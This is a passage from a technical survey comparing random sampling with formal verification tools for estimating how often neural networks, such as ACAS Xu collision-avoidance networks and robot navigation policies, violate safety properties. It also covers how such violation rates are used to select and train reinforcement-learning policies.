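Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted chance of error, and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For a million draws and 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(2/δ) is 5.30, so the margin t is √(5.30/2,000,000) = 0.0016. The true rate is then within 0.16 percentage points of the sampled rate, whether the network has two inputs or 784. A margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many draws.

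The inequality holds even for rates near 50%, where samples vary the most, so its margin is wider than necessary for small rates. At p = 0.75%, the standard deviation of the sampled rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.009 percentage points for n = 1 million draws, and about 99% of sampled rates are within 0.02 percentage points of the true rate.

A sample without any violations allows a much tighter bound. Solving Wilks's formula, which ε-ProVe applies to each cell, for the violation rate shows that after n safe draws, with confidence 1 − δ,

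p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

After a million safe draws, the rate is at most 0.00046% with 99% confidence.

### Results on φ2

Several tools have published results for property φ2 on ACAS Xu network 2_1:

| Method | Violation rate | Time | Computer | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million random draws | 0.75% | 0.6 s | Apple M2 | estimate, ±0.16 points with 99% confidence |
| ε-ProVe | at most 3.02% | 26.9 s | Apple M2 | stated confidence 99.9% |
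| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min | Intel i7-9700K, RTX 2070 Super graphics card | stated confidence 99% |
| ProbabilityBounds | 0.03% to 3.20% | 10 s | four-core Intel i7-4820K from 2013, no graphics card | certain, apart from rounding |
| ProbabilityBounds | 0.09% to 2.52% | 30 s | same | certain, apart from rounding |
| ProbabilityBounds | 0.17% to 2.07% | 60 s | same | certain, apart from rounding |
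| Exact counter with a complete verifier | none | stopped after 24 h | same as CountingProVe | would be exact |

The first two rows come from the ε-ProVe paper, in which Marzari and colleagues used random sampling as the reference. ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the region safe, which guarantees a safe rate of 96.98% after the 0.5% allowance.

All the results are compatible, and the random sample gives the narrowest range, 0.59% to 0.91%. At 99.9% confidence, a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.94% from the sample, while ε-ProVe's limit is 3.02%. ε-ProVe also took 45 times as long on the same computer. CountingProVe took about 25,000 times as long as the sample, far more than the difference in hardware could explain.

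ProVe_SLR has no published result for network 2_1, but its exact rates for three other networks allow a direct check of the samples:

| Network | ProVe_SLR | One million draws | ProbabilityBounds, 1 min | ProbabilityBounds, 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 1.44% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4_9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.15% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5_8 | 2.2% (4 h 35 min) | 2.26% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

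The samples took half a second each, while ProVe_SLR needed hours on a newer desktop with an RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. The largest difference between the two methods' rates is 0.06 points, on network 5_8, and some of that is probably rounding, since Marzari and colleagues give the exact rate to only one decimal place.

Boetius and colleagues compared ProbabilityBounds with ε-ProVe on all 36 networks to which φ2 applies, running both on the 2013 desktop. Within a minute, ProbabilityBounds had the tighter upper bound for 16 networks. This comparison appears to leave out ε-ProVe's 0.5% allowance, since it lists an upper bound of 0.00% for four networks. With the allowance included, ProbabilityBounds has the tighter bound for 27 of the 36, and its bounds are proved. ProbabilityBounds therefore has the strongest guarantee of the formal tools and is also competitive on speed, but none of these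 tools is nearly as precise as a one-second random sample.

### The samples inside CountingProVe

CountingProVe itself uses random draws to place its cuts. Marzari and colleagues used 3 million draws per cut for the ACAS Xu networks and 1.5 million for the smaller ones.

The first cut of every run samples from the whole region, so those draws are already a plain random sample. With 3 million draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% interval 0.19 percentage points wide. After all its remaining cuts and runs, CountingProVe returns a range 4.56 points wide for network 2_1. A plain sample needs about 5,100 draws for a 99% interval of that width.

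The smaller networks show the same pattern. On Model_2_56, the 1.5 million draws for the first cut would give an interval 0.27 points wide, but the published interval is 3.37 points wide.

The splitting method makes more sense for the logical formulas that Gomes and colleagues designed it for. Satisfying assignments can be so rare that uniform draws would never find one, so the method uses a special program to search for them. CountingProVe finds violations by uniform sampling, so it can place its cuts well only when violations are common enough for a plain sample to measure their rate. Its guarantee is also only probabilistic, and it doesn't show where the violations are. We see no reason to prefer it to a plain sample for estimating a violation rate.

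### Rates of zero or close to zero

A random sample can never show that the violation rate is exactly zero, and it can miss very rare violations. In the ProVe_SLR paper, Marzari and colleagues found no violations in a million random draws on a network with three inputs, while ProVe_SLR computed a violation rate of 0.00012%. They argue that an estimate may not be enough where lives or expensive hardware are at risk.

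The example is weaker evidence against sampling than it seems. At that rate, a million draws contain 1.2 violations on average, and 30% of such samples contain none. Reporting that result as a rate of 0% is a mistake. The zero-violation bound gives "at most 0.00046%", which is correct here. About 3.8 million draws would have had a 99% chance of finding a violation, and would take just over two seconds at the speed of the φ2 sample.

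In general, finding at least one violation with 99% probability takes about 4.6/p draws. At 0.6 seconds per million draws, the times are:

| Violation rate | Draws needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 4.6 million | 3 seconds |
| one in a billion | 4.6 billion | 46 minutes |
| one in a trillion | 4.6 trillion | 32 days |

Plain sampling therefore becomes impractical at some violation rate below one in a billion, although samplers designed for rare events, such as the multilevel splitting mentioned in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, can estimate lower rates.

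The formal counters have not done better than random sampling at low rates on networks of this size. On network 4_9, where 0.15% of inputs violate the property, ProbabilityBounds gave a lower bound of 0.00% after one minute and 0.03% after ten. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 15 violations. ProVe_SLR found the exact rate, but this was its slowest run. The best evidence for formal counting at low rates comes from quantized networks, such as the medical classifier for which Downing and colleagues found an exact rate of about one in eight million. Random sampling would need about 36 million draws for a 99% chance of finding at least one of those inputs.

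Unlike sampling, formal methods can prove that a violation rate is zero, but this advantage comes mainly from yes-or-no verifiers. α-β-CROWN took less than a minute and a half each to prove that networks 3_3 and 4_2 satisfy φ2. After a minute, ProbabilityBounds had shown only that their violation rates were at most 0.84% and 1.37%. For property φ3, which network 1_3 satisfies, CountingProVe gave a range of 0% to 2.30% after more than three and a half hours. Drawing a million random inputs, all of them safe, took 0.6 seconds and gives an upper limit 5,000 times lower.

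### Locating violations and proving regions safe

If 0.75% of inputs violate the property, a million random draws contain about 7,500 violations, while a yes-or-no verifier returns one. A developer can add the violating inputs to the training data or look for what they have in common. But they are isolated points, and sampling proves nothing about the inputs between them.

Formal methods can prove that whole boxes contain no violations. After one minute on network 2_1, ProbabilityBounds had proved that 97.93% of the region is safe and 0.17% violates the property. The published algorithm keeps only these totals, but it could store the boxes too.

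The usefulness of a proved map depends on the application. A shield that receives the exact input can run the network and check whether the output breaks the condition. But if the input is uncertain, for example because a distance sensor is accurate only to within a few metres, the shield needs a proof that every input consistent with the reading is safe, which no number of sampled points can provide.

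ε-ProVe falls between the two, since its boxes can contain undetected violations. The 2,462 safe boxes for network 2_1 took at least 8.6 million draws, more than eight times as many as the plain sample. The extra draws pay for the map, since the sample already gives a better estimate of the rate.

### The remaining chance of error

Any random sample can be misleading, and Boetius and colleagues consider bounds that are certain to hold preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. For the violation rate itself, however, the chance of error can be made negligible while the margin stays small. With a million draws, reducing that chance from one in 100 to one in a billion roughly doubles the margin, from 0.16 to 0.33 percentage points. Covering all 36 networks at once with 99% confidence takes a margin of 0.21 percentage points.

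At that level, other sources of error, such as a bug in the verifier, matter more. ε-ProVe and CountingProVe can also be wrong by chance, so this objection to sampling applies to them too.

Certainty matters more when the developer and the person relying on the result do not trust each other. A developer could repeat the sampling until the result looked good and report only that result, which would make the stated confidence meaningless. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the inputs independently, which takes seconds. A proved bound doesn't depend on who ran the program or how often, if the program is correct.

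### How the number of inputs changes the comparison

As with exact counting, making the undecided share k times smaller takes roughly k^(d−1) times as many cells for a region with d inputs, while making a sampling margin k times smaller takes k² times as many draws. By this rule, dividing the region gains precision faster than sampling when there are two inputs, at about the same pace when there are three, and more slowly when there are four or more. The rule ignores how long each cell takes, and inputs that barely affect the output may not count toward d, but it agrees fairly well with the published results.

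When only two inputs vary, computing proved bounds takes only seconds longer than random sampling, so it makes sense to use the proof. In the ACAS Xu robustness test, ProbabilityBounds took 21 seconds on average to bring its bounds within 0.1 percentage points of each other. A random sample needs 10.6 million draws for a 99% interval that narrow, which would take about six seconds at the speed of the φ2 sample.

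With all five inputs varying, progress is much slower. Running ProbabilityBounds for ten minutes instead of one made the gap between its bounds 1.7 times smaller on network 4_3, close to the factor of 1.8 that the rule predicts, and 3.2 times smaller on network 4_9. Taking ten times as many random draws would make a sampling interval 3.2 times narrower. After an hour, the gap for network 4_3 was 0.62 points. At the predicted pace, matching the interval from a million draws would take about half a day.

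Some five-input problems are much harder than φ2. Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on two further ACAS Xu properties that they describe as challenging:

| Property and network | 1 min | 10 min | 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ7, network 1_9 | 0% to 87.29% | 0% to 51.66% | 0% to 30.45% |
| φ8, network 2_9 | 0% to 57.82% | 0% to 34.30% | 0% to 15.23% |

After an hour, the bounds were still consistent with both no violations of φ7 and violations on 30% of the region. A random sample would be as accurate on φ7 as on φ2.

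Formal methods have mostly been unable to prove bounds for networks with more than a handful of inputs, with exceptions such as ProVe_SLR's exact count on a robot network with 13 inputs. PV timed out on the fairness problem with eight input variables, and BaB-prob handles hundreds of inputs only by estimating its probabilities from samples.

### Sampling first and proving where it matters

Sampling is good at measuring rates and verifiers are good at proving that a region is safe, so it makes sense to combine them, most simply by starting with a random sample. If the sample contains violations, the property is false, and the developer has an estimate of the violation rate and thousands of example violations. If it contains none, the developer runs a yes-or-no verifier to find out whether the rate is zero. Marzari and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu network 3_3 and one of the navigation networks,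 and a verifier confirmed that neither has any violations.

The same approach works on parts of a region. For the two-input network Model_2_68, an exact counter confirmed 250 of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe by sampling. The other two fill only 0.0017% of the square. The 250 confirmed boxes prove that the violation rate is at most about 68.9%, without the 0.5% allowance or any chance of sampling error.

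Samples can also guide the steps of a proof. Li and colleagues use samples to place cells along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses random samples and gradient descent to estimate the range of values that a hidden unit actually takes. Because this estimate may be too narrow, the method combines it with a range that is guaranteed to be wide enough, so the resulting linear bounds are still proved. In both cases the samples tighten the result, and bound propagation ensures that it is correct.

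A developer can also reverse the order, proving as much as possible first and then sampling only the undecided cells:

violation rate = share proved in violation + undecided share × violation rate in the undecided cells

In the toy network with 16 cells, one cell is violating and four are mixed, so the violation rate is 1/16 + q/4, where q is the rate inside the mixed cells. Any error in the estimate of q therefore produces an error a quarter as large in the violation rate. The true value of q is 19/32, which gives a violation rate of 27/128.

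The gain is much larger on φ2. After one minute on network 2_1, only 1.90% of the region was undecided. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million random draws from the undecided part would determine the overall violation rate to within 0.003 percentage points with 99% confidence, compared with 0.16 points for a million draws from the whole region. The inequality exaggerates the improvement because it is too cautious for the small rate in the plain sample, but the typical error would still be about ten times smaller. Even if the sample were misleading, the rate would certainly lie between 0.17% and 2.07%.

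This order also helps with rare violations, because every cell proved safe is one less to sample. If a verifier proves 99.9% of a region safe, violations that make up a billionth of the whole region make up a millionth of the rest, and sampling takes about three seconds to find one instead of 46 minutes. The benefit depends on how much of the region the verifier can decide. On network 4_9, ProbabilityBounds left 0.21% of the region undecided after an hour, so violations there would be up to 480 times easier to find. For property φ7, it left 87% undecided after a minute, so sampling only those cells would hardly help.

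## Violation rates for choosing and training control policies

A control policy is a network that chooses an action from the current state, such as a robot's sensor readings. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Developers usually compare trained policies by total reward or by how often they complete the task. Researchers adopted the violation rate because policies that do equally well on these measures can differ widely in the share of dangerous states where they choose an unsafe action.

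Dangerous situations are rare, so tests often miss differences in safety between policies. Suppose a robot finds an obstacle right in front of it once in 1,000 steps. One policy drives into the obstacle half the time, and another does so one time in 20. If each policy is tested for 1,000 steps, there is a 58% chance that neither makes a mistake. A violation rate covers only the dangerous situation, so it would be about 50% for the first policy and 5% for the second.

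### Properties and rates in ProVe

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced safe and violation rates for this purpose. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) then presented ProVe, the counter that ProVe_SLR later extended.

They write properties as simple rules of behaviour, such as "if an obstacle is close on the right, never turn right". To express this as a condition on the network, the developer measures how close an obstacle can be before a robot at top speed can no longer avoid it, which is 0.07 metres in their example. The input region then covers right-hand distances from 0 to 0.07 and other distances from 0.07 to 1. The network takes the action with the highest score, so the output condition is that "turn right" must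 score lower than "turn left".

Such a rule covers a huge range of situations, and almost every policy breaks it in some of them, so a yes-or-no verdict would rarely distinguish between policies. Like ProVe_SLR, ProVe divides the region into boxes and uses bound propagation to classify them as safe or violating. A box is safe if the interval for the forbidden action's score lies entirely below another action's interval, and violating if it lies entirely above all the others. The smallest box size matches the precision of the sensor.

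The main experiment used aircraft collision avoidance. Corsi and colleagues picked six policies from many with similar reward, choosing ones with very different violation rates on two rules. The rules forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right.

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
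| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

A reference network that satisfies 15 standard ACAS properties had an estimated violation rate of 0.56%, only slightly better than the best of the six, so the two simple rules worked almost as well as the 15 detailed ones.

The two columns rise together, with a correlation of 0.98. Corsi and colleagues got the collision figures by comparing each policy's action with the correct one in dangerous configurations from an existing dataset, not from flights. Both columns therefore measure how often a policy chooses badly in a dangerous situation. The correlation still suggests that a policy's violation rate on two rules also indicates how it handles dangers outside those rules. It may be weaker among policies with similar rates, since the six policies' rates were far apart by design.

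Corsi and colleagues also tracked the safe rate during training, for a wheeled robot and a robot arm. Early on, the safe rate was high because the untrained policies tended to stay still or move around one spot. Later it rose along with the success rate. Towards the end it became unstable and fell overall, while success stayed about the same. They attribute the fall to policies learning shorter and riskier paths. The last version of a policy may therefore be less safe than an earlier version with equal success.

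Violation rates can be hard to guess from the task. For navigation policies with memory, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimated a mean violation rate of about 1% on a 4×4 grid, about 13% on an 8×8 grid and below 1% on a 16×16 grid.

### Choosing by verdict or by rate

If some candidates have no violations, a developer can find them with a yes-or-no verifier. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* with 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. The policies came from three training algorithms, and each had reached its target in at least 96% of attempts during training. The researchers checked six properties. Three concerned driving into an obstacle when another direction was free, and three concerned turning on the spot forever.

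Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property. Only two satisfied all six properties, and both were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm. The policies that the verifier flagged also behaved badly in tests on a physical robot. These results are strong evidence that a policy can have a high success rate and still have faults, but they do not show how often each fault would occur in use.

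Checking for loops also finds failures that a rate based on single decisions misses. A robot that turns left and right forever in front of a wall never hits it, so its violation rate for collisions can be zero. To find such loops, Amir and colleagues had to verify sequences of two or 12 decisions. PPO had the fewest policies with collision violations, but 214 of its 260 policies could enter a left-right loop, compared with 145 of the 260 trained with another algorithm, Reinforce. Amir and colleagues note that PPO's record shows robustness in unusual situations, not necessarily better performance. Even the two policies that passed differed in usefulness. One needed twice as much distance to an obstacle as the other before it would drive forward.

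Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of selection to a simulated endoscope in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*. The network receives the camera image as 16 brightness values and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right, or to keep its direction. A very bright edge of the image means the colon wall is close, so each of the four properties forbids moving towards a bright edge.

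They compared plain PPO with a constrained version that also tries to keep the amount of contact with the wall below a limit. For each method, they verified 300 of the most successful policies:

| Property | PPO policies in violation | Constrained policies in violation |
|---|---|---|
| bright above: do not move up | 300 | 221 |
| bright below: do not move down | 246 | 198 |
| bright on the left: do not move left | 80 | 53 |
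| bright on the right: do not move right | 167 | 161 |
| policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of every simulated colon. The safe policy that Corsi and colleagues used in their navigation tests took a shorter path than plain PPO in three of the four colons, so choosing a safe policy did not require worse navigation.

This study used the verifier VeriNet to select policies by a pass-or-fail result and did not compute violation rates. That result was enough for the constrained policies, since three passed. VeriNet rejected all 300 plain PPO policies, and violation rates would help to rank them. A developer with ten candidates instead of 300 will often find that none pass.

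Corsi and colleagues also mapped where violations occurred while one PPO policy was running in a simulated colon, and most were at sharp bends. But they did not compare wall contact between the three safe policies and the rejected ones, so the benefit of selecting the safe policies remains unmeasured.

### Correcting a policy after training

If no candidate passes, a developer can leave the network as it is and correct its actions. A 2025 method by Marzari and colleagues uses a control barrier function, which measures how far a system is from an unsafe state. The method has four steps:

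1. During training, record the sensor readings just before each collision.
2. After training, write a property for the neighbourhood of each recorded state, and use ε-ProVe to map the parts where the policy acts unsafely.
3. Exclude those parts from the set of allowed states.
4. While the robot is moving, change its speed and direction by the smallest amount that keeps it in the allowed set.

The barrier function is

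h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (required distance)²

It is positive while the robot keeps enough distance. The correction must satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) increases with h and is zero at h = 0. Far from the obstacle, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the model of the robot's motion is accurate, the robot never gets closer than the required distance.

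Marzari and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an indoor robot and a boat that monitors water quality. They trained policies with three versions of PPO, using 15 random seeds, and evaluated them over 100 trajectories. The corrected policies had no collisions, and the success rate rose for every version. They also tested the three best policies from constrained PPO on a physical robot, where the average collision rate over ten trajectories fell from 24.9% to zero and the average success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%.

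The simulation is stronger evidence than the physical test. If the physical test had only ten trajectories in total, a robot with a 24.9% chance of collision on each would still complete all ten without a collision about 6% of the time. After 100 trajectories without a collision, the collision probability is at most 3% with 95% confidence.

It is less clear how much the map of unsafe regions contributed. The correction also uses the obstacle's position from the robot's sensors, and an ordinary barrier function with a fixed distance might have prevented the same collisions. The experiments compare policies with and without the whole correction, so they cannot isolate the map's effect. The published formula for the required distance is probably misprinted, because it makes the distance grow as the robot moves away from a mapped unsafe region.

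Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the correction cannot teach a policy to reach a goal. It also relies on properties that somebody writes by hand after training.

### Restarting training where violations occurred

Other methods change the network itself. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that restarts training near states that led to violations. When the policy causes a violation, the algorithm builds a small box around the preceding state, for example 0.05 wide in each input. It merges this "retrain area" with an earlier one if their limits differ by no more than a set amount in every input. Each new training episode then starts in a retrain area with probability ε and anywhere in the environment otherwise. ε decreases over time, so training returns mostly to ordinary starting states.

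The experiments covered two simulated running robots with a speed limit, a power grid that must avoid overloads, and a robot navigating among obstacles. The baselines were PPO, an older algorithm called TRPO, and a constrained version of each. Adding ε-retrain to each baseline gave eight methods in all, and each method was run 50 times on each of the four tasks, for a total of 1,600 runs.

For the constrained methods, the share of training steps in violation changed as follows:

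| Task | PPO: without → with ε-retrain | TRPO: without → with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| running robot 1 (Hopper) | 57% → 4% | 51% → 25% |
| running robot 2 (HalfCheetah) | 33% → 0% | 17% → 0% |
| power grid | 44% → 59% | 58% → 79% |
| navigation | 46% → 44% | 64% → 56% |

On the running robots, ε-retrain sharply reduced violations during training. But by the end, all the constrained methods met the speed limit, and those without ε-retrain earned more reward. On the power grid, ε-retrain increased violations during training, although Marzari and colleagues report that policies trained with it eventually managed the grid better than the baselines. In navigation, the constrained policies ended with similar collision costs, and ε-retrain improved their reward.

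For the unconstrained methods, ε-retrain lowered violations on the running robots but also lowered reward, because these robots get more reward by exceeding the speed limit. In navigation, it reduced collisions and raised reward for PPO, but for TRPO it improved only reward.

Marzari and colleagues then used a formal tool to compute violation rates for the navigation policies in three retrain areas, averaged over all runs:

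| Method | Area 1: without → with | Area 2: without → with | Area 3: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| constrained PPO | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
| constrained TRPO | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The rate fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the three areas came from the training of the ε-retrain policies, so those policies had already trained in similar areas. Their better results there are unsurprising and are only weak evidence of improvement in other dangerous situations. Areas chosen independently would give a fairer test.

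In difficult situations, a physical robot drove straight ahead and collided under a TRPO policy, but took a longer, safer path under an ε-retrain policy. Marzari and colleagues describe these as examples and give no collision counts. They list three requirements: a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, a signal that marks unsafe steps, and danger in the area around each collision. The power grid does not meet the third, so they restarted it from the exact recorded states.

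### Penalising violations during training

A policy can also learn from its violation rate. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adding a violation penalty reduces the number of unsafe states a policy encounters and outperforms existing methods. Their journal article builds on two methods from 2023.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the violation penalty. An ordinary safety cost is 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise, so a policy has to collide many times to learn where the danger is. The violation penalty also reflects what the policy would do in similar situations. Whenever the robot enters the region of a property, the algorithm runs the network on random states from that region and subtracts from the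 reward the share of them in which the network picks the forbidden action. The robot doesn't have to visit these states, because they are only inputs to the network.

Sampling is necessary because a formal count would be far too slow to repeat during training. On ten partly trained policies, ProVe gave a mean violation rate of 76.53% and took more than two and a half minutes. A sample of 100 states gave 76.00% in about 0.05 seconds, and a sample of 10,000 gave 76.17%. The 0.36-point gap between the larger sample's estimate and ProVe's is more than sampling error would normally produce, so ProVe's count may have been slightly too high.

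Marchesini and colleagues trained navigation policies in ten runs per method, among fixed or moving obstacles. The table adds up the formally computed violation rates on three properties for policies trained among moving obstacles. The other columns come from a larger environment that the policies had not seen in training:

| Training method | Sum of violation rates | Goals reached | Collision cost |
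|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with collision penalty | 0.44 | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 0.31 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| constrained PPO | 0.37 | 2.5 | 18.2 |

Compared with the collision penalty, the violation penalty lowered the collision cost by 30% and raised the number of goals reached by 20%. Constrained PPO had a similar collision cost but reached only a third as many goals. These results are good evidence for the violation penalty as a training method because they are based on actual collisions in a new environment. The violation rates are less convincing. For policies trained among fixed obstacles, the rates summed to 1.11 with the violation penalty and 1.21 with the collision penalty, a small difference given how much they varied between runs.

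The method needs safety properties, and hand-written ones miss some unsafe states. In one test, the unsafe states that the robot encountered matched fewer than one hand-written property on average. After each unsafe step, Marchesini and colleagues therefore add a property that forbids the same action in a small area around the state where it occurred. They acknowledge that each added property forbids only one action, although several may be unsafe in the same place.

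*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) introduces CROP, a method that removes the need for hand-written properties. CROP collects a property after every unsafe step and merges similar ones. Each property covers a box of input states, and the merged box runs from the lower of the two lower limits to the higher of the two upper limits in each input. It can therefore include states that neither original box contained, and the forbidden action may be harmless in some of them. CROP clears its list at the start of each episode, so the penalty reflects only mistakes from the current episode.

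Marzari and colleagues compared CROP with hand-written properties, a collision penalty and constrained PPO, using ten navigation runs per method. They report that CROP gave higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods, and fewer collisions both in training and in an unseen environment.

### Does a lower rate mean fewer failures?

Marzari and colleagues state in the CROP paper that a lower violation value translates directly into a lower collision cost. The best published support comes from the four methods of Marchesini and colleagues. For policies trained among moving obstacles, the methods rank in the same order by violation rate as by collision cost in the new environment. The rankings still match when the method that trained on violations is left out. But most of the pattern comes from the gap between plain PPO, which had no safety signal, and the other methods.

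In the ε-retrain experiments, the constrained PPO policies ended training with similar collision costs, although ε-retrain lowered the violation rate in the third area by a factor of eight. The rate may have revealed a danger too rare to affect the cost, or the difference in rates may not matter in practice, and the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

A more direct test would take many policies with similar reward, trained by one method, and compare each policy's violation rate with its collisions in long runs in new environments. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

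A policy with a lower violation rate can still make more mistakes in use, because a policy influences which states it visits. Suppose policy A mishandles 30% of a dangerous region and enters the region once in 1,000 steps. Policy B mishandles only 10% but drives closer to obstacles and enters the region once in 100 steps. If visits spread evenly over the region, A makes three mistakes in 10,000 steps and B makes ten.

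The real probability of failure can exceed the violation rate, although Corsi and colleagues call the rate an upper bound. This can happen when a policy often visits the violating part of a region, as with the toy network when most of its inputs fall in the upper half of the square. Corsi and colleagues support their claim with the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the states visited in 10,000 episodes were mostly far from the violating ones. That shows the rate was too pessimistic for this task, but it does not establish a general bound. They also point out that tests would probably miss rarely visited violations, which could still matter after deployment.

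Combining the violation rates of several properties requires deciding how serious each one is. Marchesini and colleagues weight all three equally, which gives the violation penalty the lowest total for moving obstacles. But for driving forward into an obstacle, constrained PPO had a violation rate of 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the violation penalty. If a forward violation counts more than about 1.4 times as much as one to the side, constrained PPO has the lower weighted total. A developer choosing a policy therefore needs the separate rates as well as the total.

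A policy trained to reduce its violation rate can also satisfy the listed properties without becoming safe or useful in other ways. Standing still satisfies every rule against driving into obstacles, which is why ProVe's early policies had high safe rates. The reward for reaching the goal discourages standing still, but it doesn't protect against dangers that no property covers. A low violation rate on the training properties is therefore weak evidence of safety, and collisions in an unseen environment are a better check. Marchesini and colleagues reply that developers of safety-critical systems usually know enough to write suitable properties, but they also found unsafe states that matched none of the hand-written ones, which suggests that this knowledge is often incomplete.

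*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) directly bounds the probability that a new policy violates a safety property during an episode. The method starts with a base policy whose violation probability it can bound from data, and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If each action becomes at most 1% more likely at each step, any 100-step episode becomes at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely, so the probability of a violation can rise by at most the same factor.

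## What a small violating fraction does and does not show

A network that violates its safety property on 0.1% of an input region may be safe enough to use or very dangerous, depending on how often it runs, who chooses its inputs and what happens after a violation. Researchers disagree about whether such a fraction can count as a safety guarantee.

### Zero violations or an acceptable rate

On the strict view, only a proof that no input in the region violates the property is a guarantee. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that errors are intolerable in avionics, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and that a proof covers every input rather than only those tested. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which trains networks to predict the state of a power grid, warns that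 a test set may miss the rare inputs with the most severe violations. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that statistical guarantees are hard to use in reasoning about larger systems. An engineer can assume a proved rule when analysing the rest of the system, but if a rule holds only 99.9% of the time, every later step of the analysis has to account for the exceptions.

The rival view is that most useful networks violate some property on some inputs, so decisions have to depend on how large the violating fraction is. All but one of the tested ACAS Xu networks violate φ2, and all but two of the 780 navigation policies in the study by Amir and colleagues fail at least one property. A yes-or-no verdict can't help someone choose among candidates that all fail, which is why Marzari and colleagues proposed counting the violating inputs.

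Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defends this view for probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a network keeps its answer when random noise changes the input. Zhao argues that when nobody is trying to cause a failure, it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and demanding zero risk is often unnecessary. Safety engineers already judge the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant by its probability of failure per demand, and flight control software by its failures per unit of time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) extends the argument to regulation, because a statistical test needs no access to a model's internals and works on models too large for formal methods, but it acknowledges that the result depends on the sampling distribution.

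Some work combines the two views. Boetius and colleagues accept a nonzero violation rate but want proved bounds on it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), on AI-run laboratories, considers statistical evidence inadequate for the most critical functions, such as emergency shutdown. It recommends putting those functions into small components that a formal tool can prove correct and allowing more flexibility elsewhere. This seems the most practical position. A network has to meet the strict standard if it is the last safeguard, but may not have to if a proved safeguard backs it up.

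### One use and many uses

A small rate means that failure is unlikely in a single use, provided that the input comes from the distribution used to compute the rate.

It does not follow that failure is unlikely over many uses. If each of 1,000 independent inputs has a 0.1% chance of being a violation, then

probability of at least one violation = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Inputs in a control system are seldom independent, because each one usually resembles the last. Dependence can make the probability much lower or higher, even if every input, taken alone, still has a 0.1% chance of being a violation:

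| Relation between the 1,000 inputs | At least one violation | Three violations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 63% | about 1 in a million |
| all identical, as with a frozen sensor | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| a sweep through 1,000 equal cells from a random start, with violations filling one cell | 100% | 0% |

The last column matters when a system can recover from one bad decision but not from several. Compared with independent inputs, a frozen sensor makes at least one violation 630 times less likely but three in a row about 1,000 times more likely. The violation rate is the same in all three cases, so a developer needs recorded sequences of inputs to tell them apart.

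Long use also requires a far lower violation rate per step. To keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 independent steps at 1%, the rate must be about one in 100,000. A controller that decides once per second makes 31.5 million decisions in a year, so the same 1% chance over a year requires a rate of about one in three billion per decision.

### Adversaries and the distance to a violation

An adversary who can choose any input in the region, rather than drawing one at random, can use any violation, however little volume the violations fill. Finding one can still be hard, since deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, but a low violation rate gives no assurance that a search will fail.

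With many inputs, rare violations can also lie very close to ordinary inputs. Take a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. Suppose the border between safe and violating inputs is flat and lies at a distance of 5 from the clean image. A noisy image is a violation only if the noise moves it more than 5 units in the direction of the border. The movement in any single direction is a normal variable with standard deviation 1, so

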